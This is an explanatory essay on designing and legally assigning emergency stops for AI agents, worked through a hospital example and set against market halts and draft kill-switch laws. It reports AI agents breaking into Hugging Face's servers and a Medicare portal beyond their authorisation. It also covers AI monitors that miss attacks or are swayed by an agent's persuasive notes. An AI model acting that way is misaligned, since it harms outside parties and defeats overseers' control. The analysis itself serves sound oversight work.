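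Staff may also disable the stop. According to the Finnish news site ETN, the security company Check Point warns that users may start to work around security mechanisms that interrupt them too readily. In a hospital this would probably happen gradually. After the third false stop, someone might raise the limit from 30 orders a minute to 60, or bypass the monitor for a busy weekend and forget to reconnect it, much as maintenance staff left an interlock bypassed at La Porte. A bypass that expires at the end of the shift would help, because someone would have to renew it each shift.

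Managers should also tell staff to expect about ten false alarms for each real one. Otherwise the supervisor will judge the alarm system by whether its last alarm was real, and her colleagues may judge her the same way.

The hospital could also simulate one danger a month. Staff would then get about 25 alarms in 14 months, and a real or simulated danger would have triggered about 15 of them. Staff who can't tell a simulated danger from a real one have a reason to take every alarm seriously. Each exercise should end as soon as the supervisor responds, before the gateway closes, because 14 full stops at $50,000 each would cost more than the monitor saves.

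### Combining several monitors

Chemical plants often install two or three sensors and set how many must detect a problem before the stop fires. In a one-of-two arrangement, either sensor can trigger the stop. Two-of-two requires both sensors, and two-of-three requires any two.

The table applies this to the hospital, assuming that each monitor detects 99% of dangerous hours, gives a false alarm in 0.1% of safe hours, and fails independently of the others.

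| Arrangement | Dangerous hours missed | False alarms in 10,000 hours | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1% | 10 | 9% |
| One of two | 0.01% | 20 | 4.8% |
| Two of two | 2% | 0.01 | 99% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03 | 97% |

One-of-two almost eliminates missed stops but doubles the false alarms, which pushes the chance that an alarm is real below the hospital's threshold. Two-of-two almost eliminates false alarms but misses twice as many dangers as a single monitor, because either monitor can block the stop by failing to react. Engineers like two-of-three because it is better than a single monitor in both respects, although it costs three times as much.

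These figures depend heavily on the monitors' errors being independent. Suppose a tenth of each monitor's errors affect all three at once. A two-of-three system then gives about one false alarm per 10,000 hours instead of 0.03, and the chance that an alarm is real falls from 97% to about 49%. The system also misses about four times as many dangers as before.

A tenth is probably far too low for monitors built on similar AI models. Developers train such models on much of the same text, so all three monitors may flag an unusual but correct cancer dose as wrong. A persuasive explanation in the agent's notes may also keep all three from raising an alarm.

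Anthropic's test gives some idea of how bad this can be, because running one monitor ten times is a bit like having ten copies of it. Axios's figures imply that the monitor caught between 23% and 47% of the attempts overall. If its misses had been independent, even a 23% catch rate would have let only about three of the 40 attacks through all ten times, but 20 got through. Adding more copies of the monitor would not have caught those 20 attacks.

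The hospital would do better with monitors that work in different ways. One could count orders, another could compare each dose with fixed limits, and a third could use an AI model to check the agent's output. But two-of-three voting would then create a new problem, because the monitors would not all measure the same thing, as three pressure sensors in a chemical plant do. If the agent started telling families about diagnoses too early, only the AI monitor would detect it, and the other two would outvote it.

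Voting therefore makes sense where the hospital can measure the same danger in several ways, such as by counting orders separately at the gateway, in the pharmacy system and in the records system. When only one monitor can detect a danger, its alarm should go to a person.

### Automatic and human triggers

Asking a person to check an alarm can greatly reduce false stops, but any harm continues during the check. Suppose 9% of alarms are real, and a pharmacist who looks at the latest orders correctly judges 90% of real alarms and 90% of false ones.

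If the stop fires automatically, the average gain per alarm is 0.09 × $950,000 − 0.91 × $50,000, or $40,000. If the stop waits for the pharmacist and she answers instantly, she misses one real danger in ten but prevents nine in ten false stops. The average gain is then 0.081 × $950,000 − 0.091 × $50,000, or about $72,000.

But she can't answer instantly. If each minute of delay causes $10,000 of harm that a stop would have prevented, asking her is worthwhile as long as she answers within 40 minutes, and at $100,000 a minute the limit falls to four minutes. Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute, which leaves no time to ask.

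The hospital can avoid much of this choice by separating a brief hold from a full stop. When the alarm sounds, the gateway could hold new medication orders for five minutes while the pharmacist reviews them. If a false hold costs $500 and a justified one gives her time to prevent the same $950,000 of harm, the threshold for holding is only about 0.05%. The monitor can therefore be much more sensitive. Frequent holds would annoy staff too, though, and the pharmacist would have to release urgent drugs first.

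OpenAI adopted a rule like this after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, severe alerts page its staff at any hour. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to carry on, which suits a low threshold. But the activity continues in the meantime, and the hospital's agent could make 3,600 calls in half an hour. Pausing an internal test usually causes little disruption, so OpenAI might do better to pause first and investigate afterwards.

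OpenAI is also working on infrastructure to end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. This seems a good compromise for many institutions, because someone who responds can prevent a false stop, but the stop still fires if nobody does.

Check Point recommends choosing the trigger according to what has gone wrong. If an attacker has hijacked the agent, ETN reports, the stop has to be immediate and automatic because people react too slowly. Check Point considers it much more common for an agent to pursue its task too single-mindedly and, for instance, delete files that are in its way. It proposes handling this by steering, or blocking the dangerous action and offering the agent a safe alternative. In the company's own experiments, steering prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as without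 any security. These were research experiments, and Check Point has an interest in the idea. The supervisor also has to know which problem she is facing, and the first few wrong orders may look the same in both cases.

Products that stop agents often leave the customer to decide when to use them. CrowdStrike, the company behind the faulty update of 2024, now sells a kill switch that lets security staff end an agent, prevent it from restarting and cut off its network access. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga objects that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". He thinks the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

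### What stock markets learned from automatic halts

Stock exchanges have used automatic stops with publicly known thresholds for decades. In the United States, trading in all shares pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the day. The two shorter pauses don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

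The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the pandemic spread. The index closed more than 7% down on three of those days, so the pause did not end the fall. But the index never fell as much as 13%, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time.

China had a much worse experience. On 4 January 2016 it introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index fell 5% and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. The index hit both limits that day. On 7 January it hit the first limit within about a quarter of an hour of the market opening, and the second within a minute or two of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

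One explanation is that traders who see a halt coming rush to sell before they lose the chance, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam described it in a theoretical model in 1994, and Chen, Petukhov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with another model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). The two Chinese limits were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first pause had good reason to sell quickly.

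The evidence from real markets is less clear, because nobody can observe how prices would have moved without the halts. An industry working group that reviewed the American halts of March 2020 concluded that they had calmed the market, and it found no significant magnet effect. China's currency was also falling in January 2016, so prices might have dropped sharply even without the rule.

The hospital's own staff could behave similarly. If clinicians can watch the agent's order count approach the limit, they may ask it to file their urgent orders before it stops, and those requests could push the count over the limit. A well-practised way to file urgent orders by hand would remove most of the reason to rush. The Chinese rule is also a reason to leave a wide gap between the limit for a brief hold and the limit for a full stop, so that clearing a five-minute backlog doesn't immediately trigger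 the full stop.

Deciding when to stop is easier in markets than in the hospital, because a 7% fall in the index is directly observable, while the hospital's monitors have to infer danger from indirect signs.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face had to make such an inference when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

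| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or stopped |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal server; it rebuilds the server and resumes testing |
| 11 July | Agents begin running commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects and contains the intrusion |
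| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible |
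| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through an AI system that sorts security signals, and the combination of signals revealed the problem. To see why combining signals helps, suppose one hour in 10,000 is dangerous, and a certain signal is ten times as common in dangerous hours as in safe ones. Seeing it raises the probability of danger only to about 0.1%. A second, unrelated signal of the same strength raises it to 1%, and a third to 9%. Any one signal alone leaves the probability far below a 5% threshold, but all three together raise it above that threshold.

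OpenAI also had early signs, but it didn't connect them. Another team had seen an agent using the agents' message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the board, so they dealt with an overloaded server and exposed credentials and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

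OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company improved the monitoring with hindsight to recognise exactly this kind of behaviour. Whether staff would have acted on the page also depends on how many false alarms they had been getting.

Hugging Face's staff contained the intrusion by closing the routes the intruder had used, rebuilding the affected machines, and revoking and replacing credentials. When OpenAI later found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. The source of the intrusion remained unknown for roughly four to seven days after detection, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had by then stopped the activity on its own systems.

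Finding the source still mattered, because only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff ended six computing jobs the agents had created, disabled 311 shared storage areas the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. Stopping the known tests was much quicker than finding out what else was running, and staff took another nine days to find and shut down the last version of the model.

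A cautious intruder is also harder to detect. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped what it could do. A monitor that reacts only to sudden damage might have missed it.

When Hugging Face began to investigate, it first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers and finished the work in hours instead of the usual days. A hospital that plans to have an AI model check its alarms should test beforehand that the model will process the evidence.

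The intrusion spread over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

### The Medicare portal, June 2026

In another incident, no alarm prompted anyone to act at the time. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

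Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the access, following a review of past tests and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The agency's staff began checking the claim after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, 88 days after the access.

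A faster stop button would not have changed any of this. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had not detected the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He was also deeply disappointed that OpenAI had delayed notifying the government.

The 36 hours in the inbox would have been the easiest delay to avoid. A detailed report from the company whose agent was involved is far stronger evidence than most automatic alarms, but the agency handled it in a daily check of messages from the public. A hospital's address for outside warnings should page someone, just as its monitors do. A hospital would find it harder to prevent a delay like the 29 days before the email, because only the developer knew about the incident. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku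 agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report, says the Australian government has since accepted a recommendation to make AI companies report such incidents immediately. Until that becomes law, the companies decide for themselves whether to disclose incidents.

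## Who may order the stop, and what does the law require?

In the Medicare incident, OpenAI knew what its agent had done and Services Australia could fix the portal, but the company took 29 days to tell the agency. Perez sees divisions like this as the main legal difficulty with AI agents. The person who notices the harm may have no power to stop the agent, and whoever has the legal power may lack the technical means. The company that profits from the agent may have little incentive to interrupt it.

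A hospital can decide for itself, before an emergency, who may press its shutdown button. The rest of the answer depends on its contracts with suppliers and on legislation, much of which is unfinished.

### Who could hold the power

| Who may order the stop | What they can see | What they can cut | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone present | Harm in front of them, such as a wrong dose | Whatever the nearest button covers | They may do nothing, or press it needlessly |
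| Trained operator, such as the night supervisor | Alarms and reports from several wards | The agent, through the gateway | She may be busy, absent or afraid of blame |
| The hospital's security team | Logs and network traffic | All the hospital's agents and their accounts | They usually can't judge a dose |
| The developer | Unusual use of the model by many customers | The model, for one customer or for all | It can't cancel orders already in the pharmacy's queue |
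| The state | Reports from companies and agencies | Whatever the law lets it order others to cut | It is slow and relies on others to act |

A nurse can see that a dose is wrong, but she can't tell whether the same thing is happening at the group's other hospitals. The developer may notice a pattern across hospitals without knowing that any particular dose is wrong. It probably makes sense to let several parties shut down different amounts of the system, and to let the most people order the stops that are smallest and easiest to reverse.

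### Anyone present

At Davis station in February 2026, everyone who passed the trapped man had the authority and the means to stop the escalator. According to Perez, two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21 a.m.

Perez cites a study of security footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, which weighs against indifference as an explanation. Some of the riders at Davis did try to help. They may not have thought of the button, or may not have realised that it was meant for them.

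After the man's death, the Boston transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. In July the same escalator trapped a second person, and someone used the stop within about two minutes. One incident can't show that the campaign worked, especially since news of the death would also have made people more alert. Still, telling staff they may press a button takes very little effort.

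The opposite worry is that people will press a stop button for no good reason. Washington's transit authority used to avoid publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. London publicises its rule that anyone who activates an emergency system without reasonable cause can be fined.

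A hospital can reduce the cost of misuse by limiting what each button does. Suppose 300 staff members can stop the whole agent, and each does so needlessly once every three years. At $50,000 per stop, the resulting 100 false stops a year would cost $5 million. If the same people could only pause new medication orders for five minutes, at $500 per pause, 100 needless pauses would cost $50,000 a year.

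Pressing the hold button should not require a login. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. A temporary nurse on her first night could also lack an account, as could a patient's relative who notices the wrong name on a drip.

### Trained operators

Escalators can have a stop button that anyone may press because stopping one is usually safe. Shutting down a refinery incorrectly can cause an explosion, so US federal law assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Other workers have a right to refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, which may protect them but doesn't shut down the plant.

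California tried to close that gap after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Its refinery rule, in force since October 2017, requires employers to ensure that any employee may recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and that the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

The hospital could copy both parts by letting any nurse recommend a full stop and letting the night supervisor order it without phoning an executive first. The second part may matter more, because an employee's recommendation is of little use if the person who receives it also needs permission.

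A recommendation can also reach someone who cannot respond. At DuPont's La Porte plant, for example, the leak had already killed the shift supervisor. The hospital could therefore turn the five-minute hold into a full stop if a nurse recommends one and nobody with authority answers before the hold ends.

The supervisor also needs protection from blame. Perez discusses the "liability sponge", a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system without real control over it. The supervisor could easily become one if managers judge her only by results. Stops made right at the hospital's 5% threshold will nearly always turn out to be needless, even if she makes no mistakes. Reviewers should ask what she knew when she pressed the button, and the hospital should promise in writing not to punish an honest stop.

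### The security team, the supplier and outsiders

The hospital's security team is best placed to act when the problem is a stolen credential or an agent that has reached a system it should not have access to. The team can also stop several agents at once. It should not need a clinician's permission to stop an agent, but it needs to tell the wards immediately so they can start their fallback plans.

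The supplier also has to be able to act alone in some cases, such as when it finds the same fault affecting hundreds of customers. A contract can specify when it may do so, whom it must warn, and how quickly it must respond when the hospital asks for a stop. The contract should also name the people at the hospital who may ask. Otherwise the supplier's night desk may spend twenty minutes checking whether the caller is entitled to close the account.

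Outsiders may also want to stop an agent. If the hospital's agent floods the ambulance service's dispatch software with requests, the ambulance service can block it but may not have the legal right to do so. In one of the cases Perez describes, LinkedIn blocked a company called hiQ from collecting data from its site with automated software. hiQ obtained a preliminary court order against the block, and more than five years passed before LinkedIn won on the basis of its user agreement. Perez expects disputes about blocking AI agents to begin with cases like this. Two institutions that work together can avoid the uncertainty by agreeing in advance that either may cut the connection.

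### Checking who gave the order

An agent that stops for anyone who asks is easy to sabotage. Perez cites a case from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) in which an agent shut itself down for a stranger using its owner's display name. The agent had relied mainly on that name and the stranger's conversational tone.

Authentication means checking that someone is who they claim to be. Because anyone can type a name or imitate a tone, it has to rely on something that an impostor can't easily copy. For the ward's button, the person's presence in a staffed ward may be enough. For an order that arrives over a network, the sender can use a digital signature, a code produced with a secret key that only the sender holds. The gateway checks the code with a matching public key. The signed order should include the time and a unique number, because an attacker could otherwise record a genuine order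 and send it again a month later.

After authentication establishes who sent a stop order, the gateway must check whether that person has the authority to give it. A pharmacist's signature may be genuine and still not entitle her to stop the agents at all 40 hospitals.

The stranger also ordered the agent to do far more than stop. A stop order that can also delete files or hand over an administrator's account is much more useful to an impostor. The hospital's stop order should end the agent's access and do nothing else. An impostor who used it could cause an outage but could not destroy the logs or take control of the agent.

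An attacker may only want to make a system unavailable to the people who need it, which security specialists call denial of service. A commentator quoted by Computer Weekly warns that a shutdown button at every major AI company would attract anyone wanting to steal it, fake an order or demand a ransom. On a smaller scale, someone could steal the hospital's stop key and use it every time the agent came back. Each person with the power to stop the agent should therefore have a separate key, so that the hospital can cancel a stolen one without disabling the others.

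Stricter checks make fake orders less likely but missed stops more likely. Suppose the hospital group requires two people to approve a stop at all 40 hospitals, and each person has a 70% chance of being reachable within five minutes. If the rule names two particular people, both will be reachable only 49% of the time. If any two people from a list of five can approve the stop, at least two will be reachable about 97% of the time. Both figures assume that each person's availability is independent of the others'. For a stop at one hospital, a second approval is probably not worth the delay.

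An order that fails the check may still be useful as a warning. If a caller claiming to be a doctor tells the supervisor that the agent is ordering fatal doses, she can place a brief hold on the agent and call the doctor back on a number from the hospital's directory. But she shouldn't assume that the tenth such call is as likely to be genuine as the first, because an attacker can phone repeatedly.

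Restarting the agent should require a stricter check than stopping it. Someone stopping it in a hurry may know almost nothing about the fault, but the person restoring its access has time to prove her identity and show that the hospital has met its conditions for a restart.

### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database shows how often anyone uses such powers. He started with 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 and set aside 80 to develop his coding rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then each coded the other 1,400 without seeing the other's answers. Excluding cases in which AI was only incidental to the harm left 1,213 incidents.

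For each incident, the models recorded what had stopped the system: an automatic cut-off inside it, a private decision such as withdrawing a product, a cut-off by a platform or cloud provider, a court order, a government order, or nothing. They also judged whether a stop would have been feasible and, where a feasible stop did not exist, whether the missing element was technical or legal.

The answer to the first question was "nothing" in roughly 80% of cases. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal, but for physical harms and agentic systems it was mostly technical.

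These two findings are not equally solid. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the models had chosen the same answer about what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but agreed on feasibility in only 60%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Perez reports 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. Working backwards gives chance agreement of about 63% on the first question and 41% on the second. Chance agreement is so high on the first question because most incidents had the same answer, "nothing", and Perez notes that kappa understates agreement in such cases. On feasibility, the models seem to have disagreed about a question that is hard to answer from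 news reports, so the finding about missing technology and missing authority deserves more caution.

Perez wrote the coding rules before the main coding began, and he registered his procedure for resolving disagreements before applying it to the whole set. But he had already looked at the disagreements in 200 incidents, and he decided the hard cases himself. Agreement between two language models doesn't prove that either is right, since both may make the same errors. Perez measures and reports this agreement but doesn't claim that it guarantees accuracy.

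Another difficulty is that the study counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agentic. Agentic incidents were also rare in the database, so the finding that agentic systems mostly lacked the technology for a stop may apply less to software that books hospital beds than it appears to. Perez also found that stops became more likely as systems became more autonomous, perhaps partly because a car that hits someone is harder to overlook than a biased score, which can go unnoticed for years.

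Legislation can quickly supply missing legal authority where the technology to carry out an order already exists. Websites could always delete intimate images posted without consent, but the person in the picture often had no practical way to make them do it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 requires covered platforms in the United States to provide a way for that person to request removal without a court order. Platforms must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. A similar law for AI agents would achieve much less if nobody had built a way to stop them.

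### The law in Europe and Asia

The main laws and proposals assign the stop to different people:

| Law or bill | Who must be able to stop the system | Who may order or request a stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider must build in the means; the deployer must oversee its use | The deployer must suspend use if it sees a risk |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No specific stop function | The European Commission may request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
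| EU rules on algorithmic trading | The trading firm | The firm's own staff |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | The largest developers | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US bill) | Companies selling advanced models | The developer |

The EU AI Act's stop-button provision, Article 14(4)(e), covers high-risk systems, including AI for the emergency triage of patients. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must make it possible for a human overseer to interrupt it. Under Article 26(5), a deployer with "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk must suspend its use.

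Perez points out that the Act does not specify who may order a suspension, what evidence they need or when the system may resume. A hospital could therefore comply with both articles and still not know whether a nurse may stop the system. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk rules, including those in both articles, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

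Under Article 93(1)(c), the European Commission can itself request that the provider of a general-purpose model, such as one that powers a chatbot, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This would reach the developer directly, but it is of little use to a hospital that needs to shut down a system urgently in the middle of the night. The article also does not set conditions for a withdrawn model's return.

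Financial regulation is more specific about who needs access to the stop. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Compliance staff must have direct access to it or be able at all times to contact someone who does. A hospital could adopt the same rule for its security team. The function cannot undo completed trades, which is where Knight Capital lost most of its money. The article that requires it does not cover restarting.

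In Korea, Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. According to Perez, the provision applies only when a government agency requests a shutdown, so it does not help the person who notices the problem first.

Perez's survey of forty instruments also covers China, Vietnam and the United States. Only seven of the instruments contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to restart. He also found that none of the leading AI developers' own safety frameworks provides for halting a model that is already running.

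### The American bills

According to Perez, no AI-specific US law gives anyone the power to halt a running system. An executive order of June 2026 recognises the risks of advanced models and agents but does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. State AI laws mostly require companies to make reports, assessments or disclosures. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

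Governments have more power where a company needs a permit. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless taxis after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. No equivalent permit exists for the hospital's agent.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed current proposal. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The account below follows Lieu's draft of 13 July. The bill covers a company's AI system if developing it used more than $100 million worth of computing power, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A hospital that merely uses such a system would have no duties under the bill.

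Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off particular users or accounts, and shut the system down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The possible incidents, which must take place outside structured testing, are:

- the sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
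- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system concealing its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The order would have to be proportionate. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, with no central button in a government building. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether to require that companies can move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Few other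 proposals cover the outage that follows a stop in this much detail.

The bill's definition of loss of control is very broad. It includes a system that acts against its operator's instructions in a "high-stakes context", so it could arguably cover a single wrong dose. In other respects the bill may be too narrow. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a structured test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not have covered the incident its sponsors cited when introducing it. OpenAI's critics could reply that it stopped being a test once the agents were on another company's servers, but the draft leaves this unclear.

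Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. That is a heavy penalty for a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earned $100 million a day would lose five times the maximum penalty by shutting down. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to comply in the meantime. If it received no answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. It would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The draft has no procedure for a company that accepts the order, fixes the fault and wants to restart three weeks later. This omission is serious because Fable 5 returned 19 days after its withdrawal, well after a 48-hour deadline would have passed.

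Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to shut down an AI system to its developer, not the government. Any company selling an advanced model in the United States would need a kill switch and would be responsible for using it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried to pass the bill in September by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected, asking, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" He proposed a committee to study the risks instead, but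 Kennedy rejected the idea, saying it would cause further delay.

A hospital needs a way to stop software that files drug orders by itself, though Paul meant this as an example of overreach. His objection is stronger against software that only gives advice, since a doctor can ignore a bad recommendation.

According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the proposed FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act's emergency power, this could apply before an incident. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of Congress announced in September, would have a federal standards agency develop ways for organisations to discover, track and control AI agents. This would probably be more useful to a hospital than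 either of the other acts' powers to stop developers.

### Should the state be able to order a stop?

The best argument for letting the state order a shutdown is that a developer may not stop its own product in time. The developer loses revenue as soon as it stops the product, while the harm from leaving it running may fall on people who have never been its customers. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that the industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal, according to MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue*.

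The US government has also shown that it will stop a model without a dedicated law. Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" against Anthropic's models in June. Anthropic opposed that order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process. A good statute would empower the government but also limit it by requiring evidence, notice to users and a right of appeal. The AI Kill Switch Act would only partly achieve this. Finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards, as someone did, probably would not count as a covered incident, and the draft would not prevent officials from using export law again.

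Opponents can cite the six-month halt to deepwater drilling that the US Department of the Interior ordered after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. As Perez recounts, a court blocked the halt, criticising the department for treating every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect. An appeals court later ruled that this did not violate the original judgment, which covered only the first order. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An AI regulator that didn't know which models shared a fault could likewise treat them all as dangerous, and a right of appeal might not be enough to correct the mistake.

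States are also slow to order a stop. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, Europe on 12 March and the United States on 13 March, and these were fast decisions by experienced regulators. In the two days between the first and last of these orders, the hospital's agent could make 345,600 calls at two calls a second. Perez concludes that courts and agencies are weakest against small harms that add up and against catastrophes that unfold before anyone can assemble the evidence. A state also can't easily stop a model that people have already downloaded. When the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete a face-recognition model, it had to rely on the company's sworn statement to confirm the deletion.

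Fake orders would be a danger even without a central button. According to a source at Anthropic, the government's phone call in June came more than four hours before its written directive. An impostor could make a similar call. If developers have to obey emergency orders quickly, they need a secure way to confirm that an order is genuine. The draft bill does not mention one.

On balance, there is a good case for a narrow state power over the largest developers, mainly as a backup for when a developer can't or won't act. It would not replace the button on the ward. Perez would go further than the current bills by imposing a legal duty to maintain a working stop at each point where someone could halt an agent. He would also give public authorities emergency power over the computing infrastructure that agents run on, and access to the evidence they need to decide.

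Older safety laws handle restarting in two ways. Under the US Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue an emergency order itself when going to court is impracticable, but the order lasts no more than 60 days, and officials must justify any longer halt by another route. Aviation regulators instead let aircraft fly again once the operator proves it has made the required repairs. An AI law could combine the two, so that an order would lapse after a fixed period unless the government renewed it, and would end sooner if the developer met published conditions.
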